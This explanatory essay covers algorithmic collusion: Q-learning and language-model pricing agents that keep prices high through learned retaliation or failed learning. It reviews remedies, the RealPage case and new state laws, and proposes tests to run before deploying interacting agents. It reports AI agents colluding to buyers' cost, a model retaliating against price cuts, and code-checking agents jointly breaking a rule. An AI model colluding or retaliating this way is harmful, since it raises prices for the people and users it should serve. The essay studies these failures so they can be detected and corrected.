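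Hiding information is difficult. *Overcoming the Current Knowledge Gap of Algorithmic "Collusion"* (Nazzini and Henderson, 2024) describes a case from Alberta's wholesale electricity market, where suppliers bid anonymously. In 2013 the market's regulator raised concerns that some were "tagging" their bids so that others could recognize them. Researchers later found that a machine-learning program could identify the bidder 86 percent of the time. The suppliers dropped the obvious patterns after the regulator's report, but within three months of the change the program was again right 82 percent of the time.

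| Remedy | If retaliation keeps prices high | If failed learning keeps prices high |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from prices not charged | Prices may stay high | Prices usually fall |
| More exploration | Prices may fall if the noise disrupts the arrangement | Prices usually fall, unless the agents discover punishment |
| Hiding rivals' prices | Prices fall | Little change |
| Separate timing of price changes | Little change if sellers see current prices | Prices fall if the learners were coupled |
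| New partners | Prices fall until the agents relearn, unless their punishments work on strangers | Prices fall unless the newcomer shares the habit |

### Penalizing retaliation

In September 2026, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, tried to remove retaliation from Q-learners in the test market. They looked at each program's last 500 rounds and compared its prices after its rival had priced low with its prices after its rival had priced high. "Low" meant below the median of recent prices. They then reduced the program's reward:

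$$\tilde{\pi} = \pi - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{2}\sum_p \left|P_L(p) - P_H(p)\right|$$

Here $P_L(p)$ is how often the program charged $p$ after a low price, $P_H(p)$ is how often it did so after a high one, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Profit $\pi$ is measured in multiples of the monopoly profit. A program that ignores its rival incurs no penalty, while one that never charges the same price after a low price as after a high one incurs the full $\lambda$ every round.

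Two programs that have stopped punishing each other could still both charge the monopoly price if neither has learned to undercut. The researchers therefore added a second treatment. Every 100 rounds, they gave each program five invented experiences in which it undercut a cooperative rival and the rival didn't retaliate.

With both treatments, the profit index fell from 0.88 to 0.003 at a penalty of $\lambda = 0.2$ and to 0.002 at $\lambda = 0.5$. A penalty of 0.05 made almost no difference. With three sellers, the index came close to zero only at the stronger penalty of 0.5. The combination also worked in a market where firms choose quantities, and it substantially lowered the index for deep Q-networks.

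On its own, the penalty at $\lambda = 0.2$ lowered prices only partly, and the invented experiences alone hardly lowered them at all. This fits a market where both causes keep prices high. The invented experiences should have helped more if the programs had just never learned that a price cut brings in more profit, and the penalty should have been enough if retaliation had been the only cause.

Another possible explanation for the penalty's effect is that it works partly by prompting exploration. Because the penalty depends on 500 rounds of behavior, a program pays nearly the same amount whatever it charges in the current round. The penalty therefore lowers the table entry for the price the program is using and leaves the entries for other prices unchanged, which could push the program to try them.

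Sivachandran and Paleja also prove that a strong enough penalty removes punishment, but the proof doesn't cover their experiments. By their formula, the penalty in this market would have to be at least about 1, twice the strongest one they tried. The proof also concerns subgame perfect rules, and almost none of the rules learned in the 2020 pricing experiment were subgame perfect.

A regulator would face a further problem, because ordinary competitors also charge less when their rivals do. Two sellers that both pass on a lower wholesale price could appear to be retaliating, and the penalty would then discourage them from lowering their prices. The treatment avoids this at the Nash price in the simulation, where costs are constant and neither seller has a reason to change its price.

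### A warning, damages and a new competitor

Garra tested remedies for language-model sellers in the same month, using DeepSeek-V3.1 and the two prompts from Fish and colleagues' experiment. With the prompt that had led to higher prices, P1, the results were:

| Remedy | Average price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 0.569 |
| Warning that someone is monitoring the market | 1.582 | 0.242 |
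| Expected damages | 1.508 | 0.080 |
| A third seller with random prices | 1.325 | −0.367 |

The damages reduced each seller's profit by $\phi_t X_{i,t}$, where $\phi_t$ is the chance of detection and $X_{i,t}$ is a running total of the seller's overcharges. The chance of detection rises with the average price. The models weren't told about this rule and saw only the lower profit. By the last 50 rounds, damages took about 4.7 percent of P1 sellers' profit.

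The design follows a 2005 model by Joseph Harrington in which a fixed fine doesn't change the price a cartel eventually settles on, but damages that grow with the overcharge do.

The third seller set its prices at random around the old Nash price of 1.47. Adding it lowered the competitive benchmark to 1.38, so the last index isn't directly comparable with the others. Adding a competitor also lowers prices in ordinary markets, so this result is less surprising than its size suggests.

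The ranking of the remedies is tentative because each condition had only seven runs. Garra also didn't force any price cuts, so nobody knows whether the original prices depended on retaliation, habit or something else. The cause may not matter much for damages, because they make high prices less profitable whatever it is. Damages should work as long as the seller responds to its own profit.

### The missing agreement

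In US and EU law, the difference between learned punishment and failed learning usually doesn't affect whether anyone has broken the law. The main provisions, Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty, concern coordination between firms. Ezrachi and Stucke, in *Sustainable and Unchallenged Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, explain that these laws generally don't cover *tacit collusion*, in which each firm independently raises its price because it expects the others to follow. Even a firm that deliberately punishes price cuts may be acting lawfully if it has no agreement or illicit contact with its rivals.

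This rule exists more for practical reasons than to endorse high prices. In 1988, a US appeals court said such pricing isn't desirable, but that courts could hardly devise an enforceable remedy for it. A judge can't realistically order a manager to ignore what a competitor charges. Authorities therefore rely mainly on blocking mergers that would make tacit collusion easier, according to Ezrachi and Stucke.

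In 2017 the US government told the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, that competing firms' separate contracts with one software provider could help prove an illegal agreement if each firm understood that the others would use the same algorithm. Firms that independently adopted similar algorithms would probably not be liable. Nazzini and Henderson note that scholars still debate whether existing law covers programs that learn to coordinate without human intent, and they leave the question open.

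### What the RealPage case was about

RealPage, the largest US provider of rent-setting software for apartment buildings, is the best-known defendant in this area. Sivachandran and Paleja cite its case as an example of pricing systems that learned cartel-like behavior without any landlord agreeing to fix prices, but the US government did not allege that.

The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes two kinds of agreement between RealPage and landlords. Landlords agreed to share confidential data about their properties and to use software that they and RealPage knew would align their prices. The software also had "guardrails" that overrode its normal calculations in ways that tended to push rents up. People wrote those rules, so the software didn't need to learn anything about rivals.

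The reported speed of the rent increases fits this account. According to ProPublica, prosecutors said one landlord began raising rents within a week of adopting the software and raised them by more than 25 percent within 11 months. Q-learners in the test market would need hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to cooperate. RealPage's lawyer told ProPublica that the company believes its use of data has led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

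In November 2025 the Justice Department and RealPage proposed a settlement, which RealPage agreed to follow while the court considered it. When recommending a rent, RealPage's software may generally use only public information and the landlord's own confidential data. Confidential data used for training must be at least 12 months old and can't come from active leases. Any limits on price changes must be the same for increases and decreases, and a monitor will check compliance for three years. Newsday reported that RealPage would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing.

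In a separate case, a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements in October 2026 worth nearly $360 million between renters and RealPage and large landlords, according to Strupp (2026), *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. Some state cases continue. A judge ruled that five attorneys general could still seek fines and injunctions, but not damages for residents already covered by the private settlements, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*. The District of Columbia's case no longer has its March 2027 trial date.

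These settlements don't resolve what the law should do about independent programs that learn to keep prices high. The federal terms would still let a program react to rents that competitors advertise publicly, and the sellers in most of the experiments had only public prices. Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, made a related criticism, telling Common Dreams that fixing prices with public data is still price fixing.

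### California and New York

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, applies to every industry. It bans using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. Troutman's *Algorithmic Accountability* quotes the law's definition, which covers any method that two or more persons use and that relies on competitor data to influence a price. The law also creates liability for coercing someone to adopt the algorithm's recommendation.

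This rule would probably not cover two sellers with separately developed programs, even if the programs had learned to punish each other. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* points out that a violation still requires a conspiracy or coercion, so the law may not prohibit much that was previously legal.

A complaint under California's antitrust law now has to make a conspiracy plausible, but it doesn't have to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. The cause of high prices is rarely clear from the prices alone, so this change could let more cases reach the stage where the parties exchange evidence. An expert with access to the programs could then force a price cut and see how the programs respond. However, federal courts may not apply the easier standard, according to Morgan Lewis' *California's Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to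 the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026).

New York's law, in force since December 15, 2025, is narrower but stricter. It applies only to residential rents and software that performs a "coordinating function" among landlords. If a landlord "knowingly or with reckless disregard" sets rents based on such software's recommendations, the law treats this as an unlawful agreement, as Foley's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025) explains. The state doesn't have to show that the landlords separately agreed with one another. A landlord can still use software that relies only on that landlord's data and doesn't share it, according to HSF Kramer's *New York's Prohibition on Algorithmic Rental Pricing Programs Goes Into Effect* (2025).

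Both states therefore focus on shared tools and shared data. This is sensible given what happened with RealPage. It may also prevent learning failures that arise when sellers run the same program, since Bichler and colleagues found that prices quickly fell to the Nash level when sellers used different algorithms. But neither law does much to stop separate programs that have learned to retaliate based on public prices.

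### Banning the algorithm itself

In 2018 Harrington proposed prohibiting certain pricing algorithms. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a ban on all algorithms that base prices on the history of rivals' prices. Such a ban would avoid the difficulty that the appeals court saw in 1988, because a court can order a company to remove a competitor's price from a program's inputs, though it can't make a manager forget that price.

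A ban that broad would prohibit a lot of ordinary competition. Nazzini and Henderson report that the most common type of rule-based pricing software reacts to competitors, for example by automatically undercutting the seller that Amazon features. They warn that blanket bans could do more harm than good.

The ban would also fail to prevent many high prices. Asker and colleagues' memoryless sellers would comply with it, as would programs whose price experiments happen to coincide. It would mainly affect enforced cooperation.

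A more precise rule would prohibit programs from responding to a price cut more harshly than an ordinary competitor would. An authority could check this with a forced-cut audit like Tran and Yu's, provided it also tested longer deviations. But enforcing the rule would require an estimate of the ordinary response, which depends on demand, and companies would dispute that estimate.

### Harm and fault

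One can object that the cause of a high price shouldn't matter, because buyers pay the same whether the sellers are threatening each other or have failed to learn. A rule based on outcomes would protect buyers in both cases, and an authority could apply it without freezing anyone's program. Britain's competition authority may already have this option.

Punishment is harder to justify when the cause of high prices is unknown. If two sellers in separate towns each charge the price that suits local demand, a fine based on an index of 0.73 would punish them because the authority misunderstood the market. A fine can also deter high prices only if someone can respond to it. A program that is still learning may respond if the fine lowers its reward, but if the program is frozen, only the company that chose it can respond.

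A company whose program never undercuts its rival has little reason to look for the problem on its own initiative. It is missing some profit, but it may still be earning much more than it would under competition. If it fixed the program, its rival would probably respond, and both could end up worse off. Damages would give the company a reason to investigate even if it had never intended to collude.

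A reasonable compromise would be to order changes whenever prices are well above a reliable benchmark, but to penalize only companies that knew about the problem or failed to run a reasonable test. New York's "reckless disregard" standard is close to this approach. Regret audits would be suitable for deciding when to order changes, since they can detect high prices from either cause, but a penalty would require more evidence about what the company knew.

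### Are the designers colluding?

Carissimo and colleagues argue that the people who configure the programs make the important strategic choices. They simulated a game in which two designers each choose a learning rate, an exploration rate and a discount factor for a Q-learner, and the two Q-learners then compete for 40,000 rounds. Each setting had ten possible values, so each designer had 1,000 combinations to choose from, making a million possible pairs. They ran every pair 40 times.

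The programs sold identical products that cost nothing to make, at whole-number prices from 0 to 6. The cheaper seller got all the customers, and demand was 6 minus the price. If both charged 1, each earned 2.50, and neither could earn more in a single round by changing its own price. If both charged 3, the monopoly price, each earned 4.50.

Only one pair of settings was a Nash equilibrium between the designers. Both chose a learning rate of 0.12, an exploration rate of 0.278 and a discount factor of 0.22. The resulting prices fluctuated a lot and averaged only slightly above the competitive level. The settings that were best for the designers jointly paired a patient program that explored often with a short-sighted one that explored little, and the short-sighted program earned more.

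Carissimo and colleagues conclude that very high prices require designers to coordinate their settings, and consider such coordination explicit collusion. They propose that companies should have to show that they chose their settings to maximize their own profit. This would put responsibility on people, who can explain their decisions and change them. It would also draw attention to vendors and platforms that supply programs to many competitors and could profit from configuring them jointly.

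But the simulation doesn't support such a general conclusion. Designers could choose only constant exploration rates, so it didn't test whether a designer would prefer exploration that fades, as it does in most of the experiments with high prices. Profits also counted from the first round, which made exploration expensive. A company that trained its program offline would face different incentives.

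In other models, prices are high even though each designer acts alone. In Conjeaud's model, firms that independently choose how much their programs explore always end up earning more than they would at the one-round Nash equilibrium. In the model by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, two sellers kept the average price at about three quarters of the monopoly level without threats or an agreement, because neither could gain noticeably by switching to another algorithm.

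High prices therefore don't prove that designers coordinated. The screening test that Carissimo and colleagues suggest doesn't prove it either, since it treats any steady price, even a competitive one, as a sign that the settings weren't in equilibrium. Two companies could also have the same settings without coordinating, if both copied them from a textbook.

Some design choices are easier to judge. Nazzini and Henderson describe a commercial repricing program with a "sleep mode" that can raise prices to a preset maximum overnight, to try to end price wars with programs that undercut it. A person decided in advance how to get prices back up, so an investigator could ask why without needing a theory of learning.

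### Two ways to misread restraint

Similar questions arise outside markets. Suppose a company has two AI agents working on the same software, and they have stopped changing each other's files. Each may have learned that interfering would provoke the other, or their early attempts may have failed for technical reasons and they never tried again.

If the company mistakes a training fault for strategy, it may add penalties for retaliation that never happens, or suspect the agents of plotting. It might also trust the truce too much. A truce that exists only because the agents are bad at interfering could end when they get better at it. This risk is plausible because, among Leibo and colleagues' apple-gathering agents, those with larger networks fired at each other more often.

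The opposite mistake is to treat a deliberate strategy as a fault that better training will fix. If the agents are deterring each other from cutting prices, more capable versions may do it more effectively. In Tran and Yu's audit, most of the language models didn't retaliate against a price cut, but GPT-5.2, one of the most capable, did. A developer that had attributed high prices to poor learning would have expected a more capable model to be less likely to retaliate.

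Whether it is worse to mistake learned cooperation for failed learning, or the reverse, depends on whether the agents' restraint is welcome. Hammond and co-authors' 2025 classification of multi-agent failures helps to judge this. It distinguishes *miscoordination*, where agents with the same goals fail to work together; *conflict*, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and *collusion*, where agents cooperate in a way that harms others.

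These categories describe what goes wrong, so each can have more than one cause. Sellers that never learned to undercut harm buyers much as colluding sellers do, but retraining might solve the problem. If two agents leave a shared task undone because each has learned to wait for the other, they are miscoordinating, and a penalty for collusion wouldn't help. A truce between rival agents isn't a failure while it lasts, but it may turn into conflict if it depended on poor learning.

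The causes also lead to different predictions:

| What changes | Enforced cooperation | Learning failure |
|---|---|---|
| Agents become more capable | Continues, perhaps with fewer weaknesses | Ends if an agent discovers the better action |
| One agent gets a new partner | Continues if the newcomer understands the punishment, otherwise stops until they relearn | Stops if it depended on the old partner, continues if the newcomer has the same habit |
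| Future rewards no longer count | Ends once the agents adapt | Often continues |

The last row is usually the most informative, because the first two allow several outcomes. Calvano and colleagues' programs, which explored at random, set competitive prices when they gave the future little weight, while programs with optimistic starting values kept their prices high. But the agents must be able to adapt. A frozen agent behaves the same way under any incentives, so researchers would have to train a separate version or, with a language model, change its instructions.

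Most of the code-checking agents in *Sticky Collusion* kept breaking the rule together after the rewards had stopped. This suggests a lasting belief about what counts as enough evidence, so correcting that belief would probably help more than weakening retaliation.

### What to test and record before deployment

Unlike competition authorities, developers can copy their agents and rerun them. Before deploying agents that will interact, they should let the agents settle into a pattern, then force one to break it in a copy of the system. For the two software agents, this could mean making one overwrite the other's file. The test should include repeated violations and deviations in both directions, because a test with a single small deviation can miss a delayed punishment or a profitable longer plan.

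An agent's response is hard to interpret without a comparison. Developers can check whether the same reaction occurs in agents for which retaliation would make no sense, such as one that works alone, one that cares only about the current step, or one that is untrained. They should also train a challenger to exploit each frozen agent, and make sure the challenger can find good strategies. In the game Pommerman, Gao and colleagues had to help their challengers explore before the challengers could beat opponents that stood still.

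New partners should include copies with no shared history, agents built on another company's model and scripted agents that cheat. In each run, evaluators should measure the effect on outsiders as well as the agents' own rewards. For the software agents, the outsiders are the people who need the software to work, and they may be worse off if neither agent will fix the other's bugs.

Much of this cannot be reconstructed later unless developers keep the right records. To copy a running system, they need the exact model versions, prompts, memories and random seeds. The reward formula matters too, because an agent that receives part of its partner's reward has a reason to cooperate without any threat. The exploration settings and the list of training partners also matter. For example, Tran and Yu's models charged the same price after training against a tit-for-tat seller and after training against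 a cheater, but only some of those trained against the cheater made undercutting unprofitable.

When agents choose at random among several actions, developers should also save the probability of each action, so that an auditor can treat random departures from the usual pattern as small experiments. Written reasoning is worth keeping too, mainly as a guide to what to test, because several models wrote about retaliating but never did.

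The tests need repeating after each significant update, because a little more self-play training made undercutting profitable again for one of Tran and Yu's models.
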